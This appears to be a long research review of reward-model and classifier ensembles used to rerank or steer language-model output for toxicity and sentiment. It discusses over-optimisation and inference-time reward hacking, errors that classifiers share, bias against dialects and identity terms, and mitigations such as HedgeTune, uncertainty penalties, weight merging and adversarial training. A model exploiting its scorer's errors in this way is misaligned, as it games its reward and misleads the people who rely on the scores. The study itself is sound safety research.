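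Ensembles improved the gold score of the chosen answers over the average single scorer by up to about 30 percent with correct labels and up to about 75 percent with a quarter of the labels reversed. Taking the minimum score or the mean minus the variance showed no over-optimisation in either case. Taking the plain mean led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy, as the gold score rose and then fell as the number of answers grew. A reward has no natural zero, so these percentages depend partly on where the scale starts and can't be compared with the win rates of Eisenstein and colleagues.

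Single scorers are vulnerable in this setting. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, used the same answers and the same kind of small scorers and saw the gold score rise and then fall in some runs. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the true quality of the best of n answers changes direction at most once as n grows.

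The most likely reason for the favourable result is that the labels were reversed at random. Random reversals affect long and short answers, or polite and rude ones, equally often, so the scorers learn no consistent wrong rule from them, and scorers that start from different seeds can overfit them in different ways. In reinforcement learning, Coste and colleagues found that the scorers disagreed much more from the outset when the labels were noisy. Averaging and disagreement penalties work best against random label errors. If annotators had instead favoured long answers regardless of content, all five scorers would have learned the same mistake.

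The synthetic setting also hides some mistakes, because the gold model is right by definition. If it gives long answers too much credit and the small scorers learn to do the same, longer answers count as a real improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues noticed the lists and the copying because they used human preferences and looked at the texts. How well Coste and colleagues' result carries over to toxicity or sentiment control therefore depends on whether the mistakes in those labels are mostly random or mostly systematic.

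For reranking, the two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found that ensembles beat single scorers. Eisenstein and colleagues' most negative findings come from reinforcement learning, where Coste and colleagues also found that the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. The studies differ more about which rule is best. Coste and colleagues, who used very small scorers, noisy labels and thousands of drafts, got better results with the cautious rules. Eisenstein and colleagues, who used larger scorers and at most 64 drafts, usually got the best results with the mean. A system that reranks a few dozen texts for sentiment is closer to Eisenstein and colleagues' setup, if its classifiers are reasonably accurate.

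The variance penalty also limited how much the scorers' disagreement grew during training. When the language model learned from the mean of noisy scorers, the variance of their ratings grew to about 2.5 times its starting value. With the penalty, the variance grew by only about 20 percent. This suggests that plain averaging let the language model exploit individual scorers that gave overly high ratings, and that the penalty largely prevented this. It doesn't show that the penalty stopped the model from exploiting errors that all the scorers shared, since those leave the variance unchanged.

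It is less clear how many scorers are enough. Coste and colleagues saw a noticeable gap between ensembles of three and four, but usually little difference between four and five. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) nevertheless cites them for finding no gain beyond three members, and so uses three. It replaces the separate scorers with a single network with three output layers, and reports that this reduced over-optimisation in reinforcement learning, again using a larger reward model in place of human judgement.

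A large improvement from three scorers to four is also hard to explain by number alone. If the scorers' errors had a correlation of 0.6, the formula in the previous section would put the error variance of their average at 0.73 for three, 0.70 for four and 0.68 for five, in units of one scorer's variance. The fourth scorer may have been a good one. Separating the effect of the number of scorers from that of their individual quality requires testing different combinations of the same size.

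### Every subset of five judges

In 2026, Afrin and Shihab tested all 31 subsets of five reward models: three versions of DeBERTa, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral. They averaged the results over all subsets of each size. They used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, so they could measure quality exactly by checking the final answer. SmolLM2, a small language model with 360 million parameters, wrote 32 candidate solutions to each problem. Every reward model and combination rule chose from the same candidates on 120 test problems.

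Using all five judges instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 0.028 (95 percent interval 0.003 to 0.058). That is between three and four more problems out of 120, and the interval barely excludes zero. There is much stronger evidence that the ensemble reduced overrating of the chosen solution, which fell by 0.107 (interval 0.080 to 0.139). An ensemble can therefore reduce overrating without choosing much better text.

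The shares that Afrin and Shihab report for the full set of judges and 32 candidates correspond to these counts.

| Rule | Correct choices out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
| CARE | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean with a disagreement penalty | 13 |
| Weights fitted to the judges' errors | 13 |
| Always choosing a correct solution if there is one | 44 |

CARE is a published method that tries to estimate hidden factors biasing several judges at once. The researchers chose the best single judge, the fitted weights and the size of the penalty on separate data. None of the rules differed reliably from the mean in how often it chose correctly, and the three best were ahead by one problem. The rules did differ in how much they overrated their choices. The best single judge overrated its choices by 0.104 more than the mean did, and only the fitted weights did no worse than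 the mean. Taking the minimum is mainly meant to be cautious, but it did not make the scores of the chosen solutions more trustworthy.

All the rules missed most of the correct solutions. SmolLM2 solved only 3 percent of the problems per attempt, so the candidates for a problem usually included only one or two correct solutions among many wrong ones, or none at all. The judges were also general reward models, not specialists in mathematics. A dedicated sentiment classifier should identify its target more easily, especially after a neutral prompt, where about half of the base model's continuations may already be positive. The audit is a better guide to the hard cases in the DExperts experiments, where all 25 of the base model's continuations were negative. When the wanted text is that rare, generating more or better candidates may help more than adding scorers.

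A scorer can be accurate on a mixed set of texts and still choose poorly among drafts for one prompt. Afrin and Shihab describe an audit by Landesberg (2026) of 5,000 prompts, each with four answers. A judge was much less useful for selecting answers than its overall correlation with the correct labels suggested, because much of that correlation came from differences between prompts. A toxicity classifier could have the same flaw if it mostly detects hostile prompts and can't identify the mildest of several replies to the same prompt.

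### Open-ended text has no answer key

In an earlier experiment, Afrin and Shihab compared one DeBERTa judge with a set of four judges from three model families. Two small generators wrote the candidates, and the single judge or the set chose from 32 of them for each of 200 test prompts. Afrin and Shihab measured quality with a held-out reward model based on Llama.

| Generator | Judges | Overrating of the chosen text | Shortfall from the best candidate |
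|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1 | 1.19 | 1.80 |
| SmolLM2 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen | 1 | 1.27 | 1.72 |
| Qwen | 4 | 0.69 | 1.45 |

Overrating fell by a third for one generator and by nearly half for the other, but the shortfall in quality shrank by only 10 and 16 percent. The pattern was the same in the mathematics audit, but this comparison is less reliable because the added judges may simply have been better than the DeBERTa judge. The four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That figure may be too low, since noise in the held-out model's ratings looks like an error that all the judges share.

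In a smaller test with 120 prompts and one judge, the largest error among the candidates averaged 0.23 for two candidates, 0.79 for eight and 1.16 for 32. The growth slowed as candidates were added, in line with the theory. Adding a second judge reduced the error at 32 candidates by only about an eighth, to 1.02.

Afrin and Shihab also trained one language model on the prompts about which the judges disagreed most and another on random prompts. The first scored higher with a held-out judge in all three repetitions, by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002, but three repetitions are too few to rule out chance. In a 2022 study that Afrin and Shihab cite, Gleave and Irving found that choosing data by ensemble uncertainty was no better than choosing at random, and that the uncertainty was only weakly related to the scorers' errors. If toxicity classifiers behave similarly, their disagreement would be a poor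 guide to which texts need human review.

The choice of held-out scorer can matter as much as the ensemble. In another test, Afrin and Shihab rated the same candidates with two held-out scorers, one based on Llama and one on Mistral. On mathematics problems, the two sets of ratings had a rank correlation of 0.42. When at least one of eight candidates was correct, the Llama scorer ranked a correct one first 73 percent of the time and the Mistral scorer 66 percent, compared with 62 percent for an ensemble of DeBERTa judges. On open-ended prompts, the correlation was −0.21, so answers that one scorer rated higher tended to get lower ratings from the other. The estimated shortfall of the chosen answers was 4.0 with one scorer and 7.3 with the other.

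Tone has no definitive correct answers against which to check the scorers. Dedicated sentiment classifiers probably agree more than these general reward models did, but the three that Lorandi and Belz used still differed by up to 17 points on GeDi's texts. The conclusion of an experiment comparing one classifier with five could therefore depend on which held-out classifier measures the outcome, unless people also rate the texts.

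## Which errors do toxicity and sentiment classifiers share?

Two toxicity classifiers can make the same kind of mistake, such as rating harmless mentions of gay people as toxic, but on different texts. Averaging their scores still helps in that case, but it doesn't help when both misjudge the same text in the same direction.

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) used four current language models from Chinese developers as classifiers and counted the texts that all four misclassified. On the 3,728 short texts of HateCheck, a test suite for hate speech, each model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hateful and on harmless texts) of 95 to 97 percent. All four misclassified 26 of these texts, whereas independent errors would have produced about 2.7 such cases. On about 4,880 film reviews, all four got the sentiment wrong 170 times, compared with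 0.14 expected from independent errors.

Many of these errors are disputable. Of the 26 texts, 24 were abuse such as "You are human garbage", which HateCheck labels non-hateful because it doesn't target a protected group. Nearly half of the 170 reviews were negative ones that crowd workers had edited to make them positive. The models' explanations mentioned leftover criticism or sarcasm, so some of those edits may have failed. All four models also used the same prompt, which may have made them more alike. Still, an ensemble of these models would steer away from general abuse even if the user wanted to remove only hate speech, and the user couldn't detect this from the models' agreement.

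### Identity words and dialect

In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to Perspective and to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They masked words in misclassified texts to measure how much each word contributed to the score. Words such as "gay" and "jews" pushed harmless texts towards a hateful rating, while "lucky" and "health" pushed hateful texts towards a harmless one. They also swapped terms for minorities with terms for the corresponding majority. On average, every service gave higher hate scores to the versions that mentioned LGBTQIA+ people.

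Outsiders can't inspect the companies' training data, so the audit doesn't show whether the services learned this fault separately. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak et al., 2021) gives a reason to expect the fault in classifiers trained on almost any collection of online comments. Many toxic comments attack minorities, so words for these groups appear unusually often in the toxic examples. Annotators unfamiliar with African American English also tend to misjudge it as toxic. Two classifiers trained on different comments could therefore learn the same fault.

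Not every system relies on keywords, though. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven moderation systems and found that they often treated the same content differently. Some of the test sentences praised a group but referred to it with a slur. According to a summary by the Annenberg School for Communication, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated the slur as harmful despite the praise, while other systems seemed to go by the overall sentiment. In an ensemble that included both kinds of system, the classifiers would at least give conflicting results for such sentences.

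False alarms on dialect vary between systems too. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models were on average 4 percent less accurate at predicting human preferences for texts in African American English than for texts in mainstream English, and often scored the dialect lower. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the safety filters of image generators with prompts in five dialects, including Jamaican and Indian English. One text filter flagged too many harmless dialect prompts, while OpenAI's moderation service missed too many toxic ones. Averaging the scores of these two systems might cancel part of the error.

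### Abuse that classifiers miss

Implicit abuse belittles a group through stereotypes, irony or coded language rather than slurs. Hartmann and colleagues compared the services on ToxiGen, a mostly machine-written collection of implicit hate, and HateXplain, a collection of short, explicit posts.

| Service | Implicit hate missed (%) | Explicit hate missed (%) | False alarms in the explicit collection (%) |
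|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 52 | 20 | 44 |
| Google | 36 | 4 | 77 |
| Microsoft | 64 | 10 | 61 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 9 | 41 |
| Perspective | 75 | 21 | 42 |

All five services missed much more implicit than explicit hate. OpenAI's 33 percent miss rate may be too low, since its reported accuracy of 70 percent on the same balanced data would imply that it missed about 54 percent. If the services' errors were independent, all five would miss the same implicit text only about 3 percent of the time, but the audit doesn't report how often this happened.

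Perspective's 75 percent miss rate overstates the problem for steering, because it depends on the score above which a text counts as hateful, whereas steering mostly depends on which text scores higher. In a random pair of one hateful and one harmless ToxiGen text, Perspective gave the hateful one the higher score 83 percent of the time. Google's service did so only 65 percent of the time, although it missed far fewer hateful texts.

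Classifiers can also miss explicit abuse if it targets a particular group. HateCheck has 421 sentence templates, each repeated for seven groups with only the group changed. In Wang and Song's test, one model classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Three of the four models missed hateful sentences about women more often than those about the other six groups, by 8.3, 4.4 and 1.6 percentage points. Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, didn't significantly reduce the gap. A 2021 test of older classifiers had found a similar one. The fourth model missed only two of the hateful sentences about women, so it could correct the others if the aggregation rule gave its score enough weight.

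### Damaged and unfamiliar text

There is less evidence that classifiers share errors on damaged text. Bing and Shao's two held-out sentiment classifiers, for example, disagreed sharply on such text. Averaging their scores would have helped a little, but neither score was very informative.

Some errors come from how the test is run. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, point out that stopping every text after 20 tokens can cut a word short and leave something that looks vulgar, such as "ass". Any classifier that reacts to vulgar words could mistake the fragment for one. Welbl and colleagues recommend generating longer samples and removing the unfinished sentence at the end.

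Misspellings seem to cause fewer problems. They accounted for at most 3 percent of the missed hate speech that Hartmann and colleagues examined by hand for each service. But grammatical text can also differ from a classifier's training data. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* notes that Perspective was trained on forum comments, not on the output of language models, and *HateBench* (2025) found that hate-speech detectors perform poorly on text from newer language models. All steered text is machine-written, so a classifier's accuracy on human comments may overstate how well it will guide generation.

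### How false alarms suppress harmless text

A moderate false alarm can remove a word from steered text almost entirely. Suppose a toxicity classifier gives a sentence a 0.95 probability of being harmless with most next words, but only 0.60 if the next word is "gay". Steering at strength 1 multiplies the odds of "gay" relative to those other words by 0.63. The factor falls to 0.16 at strength 4 and 0.01 at strength 10. Averaging the classifier with another that has the same bias leaves these factors unchanged.

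Welbl and colleagues tested ways to reduce toxicity in a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. They removed training documents that Perspective rated as too toxic, filtered finished texts with another classifier, steered with PPLM, and tried combinations of these methods. Without any of them, Perspective rated at least one of 25 continuations as toxic for 44 percent of harmless prompts. The output filter alone reduced this to 5 percent, and adding the strictest training filter reduced it to 1 percent.

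Human judges confirmed that toxicity had fallen. But they judged most of the texts that Perspective still scored above 0.75 after strong filtering to be harmless. Of the texts from the most strictly filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2 percent contained the word "gay". Lowering the score further might therefore mostly remove harmless text.

The researchers also used tweets in African American English and in what they call White-aligned English as prompts. The automatic figure is again the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation out of 25. The human figure is the average rating on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (toxic).

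| Language model | Dialect of prompt | Perspective (%) | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | African American English | 72 | 0.11 |
| Unfiltered | White-aligned English | 59 | 0.10 |
| Filtered training data | African American English | 22 | 0.02 |
| Filtered training data | White-aligned English | 14 | 0.04 |

Perspective rated continuations of the African American English prompts as more toxic both before and after filtering, but the human judges found little difference. Perspective may be mistaking dialect for toxicity, but these results don't prove it, because each human figure comes from only 100 samples, with a standard error of up to 0.04, and the automatic measure counts only the most toxic of 25 texts.

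Filtering also reduced the language model's accuracy more on text about female actors than on text about male actors, although the unfiltered model predicted both almost equally well. The drop was also larger for African American English than for White-aligned English.

Xu and colleagues found the same pattern with four ways of detoxifying GPT-2: fine-tuning on harmless comments, PPLM, GeDi, and choosing the least toxic of ten texts. They measured the perplexity that the steered models assigned to harmless tweets written by people. Higher perplexity means a model is less likely to write such text. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 for tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 for tweets that mentioned minorities. Without GeDi, perplexity was about three times as high for African American English as for White-aligned English. This ratio rose to almost 400 as the researchers increased GeDi's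 strength.

Crowd workers compared each method's continuations with plain GPT-2's, using the openings of 50 tweets in each dialect. All four methods reduced toxicity, but their text was less fluent and strayed further from the topic when the opening was in African American English. Workers preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic only half as often when the opening was in African American English as when it was in White-aligned English.

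All four methods learned from the same collection of comments, so the experiment doesn't show whether scorers with different labels would have prevented this. Xu and colleagues expect a similar problem when steering sentiment, because sentiment data is often biased against certain racial groups, but they didn't test it. More recently, Mire and colleagues found that reward models steer conversations towards mainstream English even when the user writes in African American English.

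### When labels, guidance and grades have one source

Evaluation can miss an error that is present in the training labels, the classifier that steers generation and the classifier that grades the output. Suppose annotators wrongly marked harmless sentences about gay people as toxic. A classifier trained on those labels will steer text generation away from the subject, and a grading classifier trained on similar labels will count the absence of such sentences as a reduction in toxicity.

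*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 29 used it to filter training text and 61 used it to evaluate language models. In some influential work, Perspective both supplied labels and graded the resulting models. The review gives DExperts as an example, but humans labeled the comments used to train its experts. A weaker risk of shared errors remains, because those comments, like Perspective, came from Jigsaw.

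Filtering text with one toxicity classifier and grading it with another doesn't necessarily make the two judgments independent. Welbl and colleagues chose a different classifier for their output filter so that Perspective wouldn't both filter and grade the text. But they trained it on Civil Comments, the same Jigsaw dataset used to train DExperts' toxicity experts. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, was also trained on Jigsaw's data. An ensemble of Perspective, Detoxify and that filter would therefore largely reflect one view of what counts as toxic, even though the three models were trained separately.

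A commercial scorer can also change between studies. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of prompts for testing detoxification. The number of prompts rated toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was the same. When they rescored published output from UDDIA, a detoxification method, the average toxicity of the most toxic of 25 continuations per prompt fell from 33.2 to 23.6 percent.

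UDDIA's developers compared their results with older scores from the DExperts paper. If the scoring service has become more lenient in the meantime, such a comparison makes the newer method look better than it is. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing the generated texts with the date of scoring, and rescoring all the texts together before any comparison.

That will soon be impossible with Perspective, which will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model without renaming it. In their review of Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues therefore recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with public weights and fixed versions.

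### Checking an ensemble for errors it shares

A sound check of the ensemble starts with a held-out scorer trained on labels from a different source. The scorer should preferably also be built on a different pretrained model, since reward models that share one tend to share errors. Even then, it may make the same mistakes as the ensemble, just as the four models in Wang and Song's test often made the same mistakes as each other. It may also define the attribute differently, in which case some of the apparent errors will only be disagreements about what counts as toxic.

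Human judges should rate the attribute and fluency separately, because a text can convey the right sentiment and still be garbled. But their ratings are noisy. Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each text and measured an agreement of 0.49, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Judges who don't know a dialect can also make the same mistake as the classifier.

The choice of texts also affects which errors are found. Toxic output was rare after filtering, so Welbl and colleagues gave their judges extra texts with high Perspective scores and corrected for this in the averages. This finds false alarms efficiently but will turn up few examples of implicit abuse with low Perspective scores. Finding those would also require a random sample, or one chosen by an unrelated scorer. Even then, sampling the output would miss the harmless text that steering has prevented.

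Evaluators should also compare a single scorer with an ensemble at the same KL divergence from the base model, since the ensemble may otherwise produce more fluent text only because it steers less. They can do this by running both at several guidance strengths and comparing attribute and fluency ratings where the divergences match.

Equal divergence can still conceal very unequal harm. Suppose 5 percent of the base model's texts mention gay people, and steering removes all of them but leaves the proportions of the rest unchanged. The KL divergence is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, compared with up to 3.2 for choosing the best of 64 drafts. Welbl and colleagues prove something similar for the loss per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity. If an output filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the loss per token on a text of n tokens rises by at most

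−(ln ε) / n

The limit is 0.046 when a text has 100 tokens and ε is 0.01, even though filtering could have made that text nearly 100 times rarer.

Paired prompts can reveal this kind of suppression. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the group they mention, as in HateCheck's templates, or express the same content in two dialects, as in Xu and colleagues' tweets. Judges can then compare how fluent the steered text is for each prompt and how often it stays on topic. This method can detect suppression only for the groups and dialects that the researchers include.

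## Can a cheaper safeguard replace an ensemble?

The compute an ensemble needs depends mostly on how many ratings its scorers make. In token-level guidance, J scorers that each rate V candidate tokens at L positions make J · V · L ratings per text. In reranking, they make J · n ratings for n drafts. Five scorers therefore make 100,000 ratings to guide a 100-token text with 200 candidates per position, but only 320 to rerank 64 drafts.

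Some of these ratings take more compute than others. To rate a draft, a scorer reads all 100 tokens. To rate a candidate token, it may need to read only that token if it has stored its computations for the text so far. Reranking also requires the base model to write 64 texts instead of one. The table's unit is the compute needed to write one token, and the table assumes that a scorer can read a token with a tenth of that.

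| Method | Writing | Reading, one scorer | Reading, five scorers | Total, one scorer | Total, five scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level guidance, 200 candidates | 100 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 2,100 | 10,100 |
| Token-level guidance as in GeDi | 100 | 20 | 100 | 120 | 200 |
| Reranking, 64 drafts | 6,400 | 640 | 3,200 | 7,040 | 9,600 |

GeDi uses so little compute because two passes per position rate the whole vocabulary. Going from one scorer to five multiplies total compute by almost five when the scorers rate candidates one at a time, but by only 1.4 in reranking, where writing the drafts takes the most compute. If each scorer were as large as the base model, the reranking factor would be 3.

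Fu and Xue (2026) timed the scoring step alone in *UMM-RM*, using reward models with 1.1 billion parameters. One model took 0.38 seconds to score a batch of 32 texts, and an ensemble of four took 1.54 seconds. Training time rose from about one hour to four.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that ensembles are impractical mainly because a good reward model takes about as much computing to train as a language model, so organisations typically train only one per domain. This objection is fair for large reward models but weaker for sentiment and toxicity, where small classifiers take little computing to train and some are free to download.

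There are four main substitutes, and each addresses a different failure.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Extra cost per rated text | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker selection | The search reaches text that the scorer overrates | None | The scorer's errors |
| Penalty on unfamiliar text | The scorer extrapolates beyond its training data | About one more scorer | Errors on ordinary-looking text |
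| Several scorers merged into one | Errors that vary between training runs | None | Errors that every run learns |
| Training on text that fooled the scorer | Flaws that a search has already found | None | Flaws that nobody has looked for |

### Selecting less strongly

Stopping the search earlier is the safeguard that takes the least compute, but it is hard to know where to stop. A system can stop earlier by choosing among fewer drafts, lowering the guidance strength or adding a KL penalty like PPLM's.

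Khalaf and colleagues calculate the stopping point for reranking. They first replace each draft's score with its percentile u among the base model's drafts, so u = 0.9 means that the scorer prefers the draft to 90 percent of the others. Let q(u) be the average true quality of drafts at percentile u. The best of n drafts lands at percentile u with density n · uⁿ⁻¹, so its expected quality is

∫ q(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du, with u running from 0 to 1

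In one example, quality q(u) is proportional to u¹² · (1 − u), scaled to a maximum of 1. It rises until the 92nd percentile and then falls to zero at the 100th, where the scorer is least accurate.

| Number of drafts | Expected true quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.68 |
| 32 | 0.55 |
| 80 | 0.32 |

The draft the scorer rates highest out of 12 is on average at percentile 12/13, where quality peaks. HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, finds this best number of drafts, n, from a sample of drafts rated by both the scorer and a more trustworthy source, such as a stronger model. One sample is enough because the formula reweights the same drafts for each n.

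HedgeTune can also keep n fixed and make the choice less strict. In soft best-of-n, a draft at percentile u is chosen with probability proportional to exp(λu). At λ = 0, all drafts are equally likely to be chosen, and as λ grows, the method approaches ordinary reranking. At λ = 10, a draft at percentile 0.99 is about 2.5 times as likely to be chosen as one at 0.90.

To test this, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and reversed the scorer's ratings among the top 5 percent. With about 50 or more drafts, soft selection with a tuned λ gave about 10 percent higher quality than ordinary reranking. They also tested this method with small reward models on the answers from Coste and colleagues' experiment. Where quality rose and then fell as drafts were added, tuned selection reached the peak and avoided most of the decline. Some scorers were so poor that picking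 a draft at random beat any selection by score. In a few runs, quality stayed flat or fell at first and rose only with many more drafts, so stopping at the first decline would have missed the gain.

Yu and colleagues object that the method improves little on ordinary reranking. The results partly support them, since soft selection matched the peak performance of ordinary reranking with a well-chosen number of drafts. Its improvement was over reranking with too many drafts.

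Weaker selection doesn't make the scorer more accurate, but an ensemble can. In Afrin and Shihab's model, where quality and errors are normally distributed, adding drafts never lowers quality, so weaker selection would only reduce it. Adding scorers still improves quality.

HedgeTune might also help set the guidance strength. The proof that quality changes direction at most once also covers distributions that multiply the base probability by exp(λ · score), which is the form guided decoding aims for. But token-level steering only approximates such a distribution, and Khalaf and colleagues tested only reranking.

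### A penalty for unfamiliar text

A system can also search as hard as before but mark down text on which the scorer is probably extrapolating. Yu and colleagues do this with a single reward model. For each text, they take the vector T that the reward model computes at one of its layers, and train a small network to predict it. The training texts are ordinary answers from the base model and need no labels. On similar texts the prediction P is close to T, while on unusual ones it tends to miss, so the squared distance between the two vectors serves as a measure of unfamiliarity:

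cautious score = s − λ · ‖P − T‖²

Here s is the reward model's score and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Yu and colleagues had a Llama model with 3 billion parameters write up to 512 answers to each question. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, but also tested it on MATH-500, which has harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

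| Selection by | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, best n | MATH-500, n = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best n | BigBench-Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the combination beat the reward model even at the reward model's best n, a gain that weaker selection could not have produced. But on the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked best, so the penalty's large advantage there reflects the reward model's poor performance as much as the penalty's effectiveness.

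In one published case, a long, wrong answer to a question about laundry ranked first of 1,000 under the reward model and 996th with the penalty. It lacked the required final line with the numerical answer, which ordinary answers include. Some of the penalty's gain may therefore come from enforcing a format, and a sentiment task has no such format.

The predictor's target and size also matter. Yu and colleagues used the reward model's features as the target and reached 81.0 percent accuracy at 512 answers. When they used the features of a randomly initialised network instead, accuracy never exceeded 74.9 percent. A larger predictor that matched T more closely did slightly worse than a small one, probably because it also predicted T well for unusual text.

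This penalty could catch an error that an ensemble misses. If five sentiment classifiers all give "superb superb superb" a high score, their disagreement is small, but the text is unlike anything in ordinary reviews. A fluent, sarcastic complaint would escape the penalty because it looks like many other reviews. Yu and colleagues prove that the penalty improves on ordinary reranking in a simplified linear model, which excludes cases like the sarcastic complaint by assuming that the scorer is exactly right about all familiar features and wrong only about unfamiliar ones.

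Steering is also often used to produce text that the base model rarely writes. When GPT-2 continues a prompt negatively 25 times out of 25, a positive continuation is unusual, and a predictor trained on the base model's output might penalise it. Training the predictor on the classifier's training reviews would avoid some of this, but the predictor would still penalise dialects and subjects that are rare in those reviews, as a penalty on disagreement would.

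### Folding several scorers into one

If an ensemble takes too much compute to run, one can train several scorers and merge them into a single network before use. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) starts several reward models from one pretrained language model, fine-tunes each with a different order of examples and slightly different settings, and averages each weight across the models. The merged network takes no more compute to run than one member. Averaging works only because the shared pretraining keeps the fine-tuned networks similar, so networks trained from scratch can't be merged this way.

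Ramé and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. Averaging two scorers' weights gave better results than averaging their scores, both in reranking and in reinforcement learning, and required half the scoring computation. Merging six scorers improved the results further. A language model trained with a merged scorer won 79.4 percent of comparisons against one trained with a single scorer. But the same large language model supplied the training labels and judged these comparisons, so mistakes in its labels would count as successes. They also didn't test larger ensembles because of the computing resources they require, so the experiment doesn't show how six merged scorers compare with six separate ones.

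An analysis by Ramé and colleagues suggests that merging classifiers preserves less of their diversity than an ensemble does. They study a simplified two-layer classifier in which each training run learns a given feature with probability p. Averaging the scores of many runs gives the feature a weight proportional to p. Averaging their parameters into one merged scorer gives it a weight proportional to p², because averaging weakens the feature in both layers. Suppose that 90 percent of runs learn to recognise praise and 20 percent learn some quirk of the training data. An ensemble then weights praise 4.5 times as heavily as the quirk, and the merged scorer weights it about 20 times as heavily.

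Merging therefore suppresses errors that only some runs learn more than averaging scores does. In a test with a quarter of the training labels reversed, the merged scorer reproduced fewer of the wrong labels and was slightly more accurate on new summaries. But an error that every run learns has p = 1, and both methods keep it at full weight. Ramé and colleagues argue that features common to all runs tend to generalise. Eisenstein and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt this, since all their scorers learned to reward lists even though people hadn't particularly preferred them.

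Merging also gives up two advantages of a full ensemble. The merged members must share a pretrained model, but Eisenstein and colleagues got their best ensembles by varying the pretraining. A merged scorer also returns only one score, so a system cannot take the minimum of the members' scores or penalise disagreement between them.

A network with several output layers, as in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, keeps the separate scores and still needs only one pass through most of the network. But the output layers all receive the same features, so if those features represent a sarcastic complaint as praise, no output layer is likely to correct the error. Low-rank adapters allow more variety because they change the features too. Each adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to the weights of a shared network. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter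 of rank 8 adds only 0.4 percent more parameters. Adapters save more memory than computation, because each one normally needs its own pass. Fu and Xue cite a 2024 comparison by Zhang, Chen and colleagues in which ensembles of adapters were less prone to over-optimisation than ensembles of output layers.

Fu and Xue create the diversity inside one network. They copy its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, into eight "experts". One expert is always active, while a router chooses among the other seven for each token. They train the network on people's preferences, then merge the experts into one ordinary network. The always-active expert gets 75 percent of the weight, and the others share the rest according to 1,000 preference pairs. Training took about two hours, half as long as for the ensemble of four, and scoring was as fast as with a single model.

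They then trained language models with each kind of scorer and had GPT-4.1 nano compare the models' answers. "Four" and "six" refer to the number of routed experts active per token during training.

| Merged scorer against an ensemble of four | Wins (%) | Ties (%) | Losses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four experts, against the mean | 11.8 | 71.1 | 17.1 |
| Six experts, against the mean | 22.0 | 60.4 | 17.6 |
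| Six experts, against the minimum | 28.3 | 60.2 | 11.5 |
| Six experts, against the mean with a variance penalty | 23.9 | 62.4 | 13.7 |

The merged scorer did about as well as the plain mean with a quarter of the scoring compute. But the scorers were weak. On one test of helpfulness, the single model matched people's preferences only 44.6 percent of the time, worse than guessing, and the best merged model reached 57.6 percent.

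Merging may also have removed some of the protection. With six active experts, quality reached a higher peak with the merged scorer but then declined, while it generally kept rising with the unmerged version. With four, quality stayed fairly stable with the merged scorer. The larger reward model used to measure quality was trained on the same preferences as the scorers, so these curves might not show errors that all of the models shared.

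### Training on text that fooled the scorer

Adversarial training tries to correct the scorer's errors rather than work around them, as the safeguards so far do. It searches for bad text that the scorer rates highly and adds it to the training data with a low rating. The extra work is done before the scorer is used, and the finished scorer runs at its normal speed. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* generates such text with reinforcement learning and reports that the retrained scorers were harder to exploit and led to better language models.

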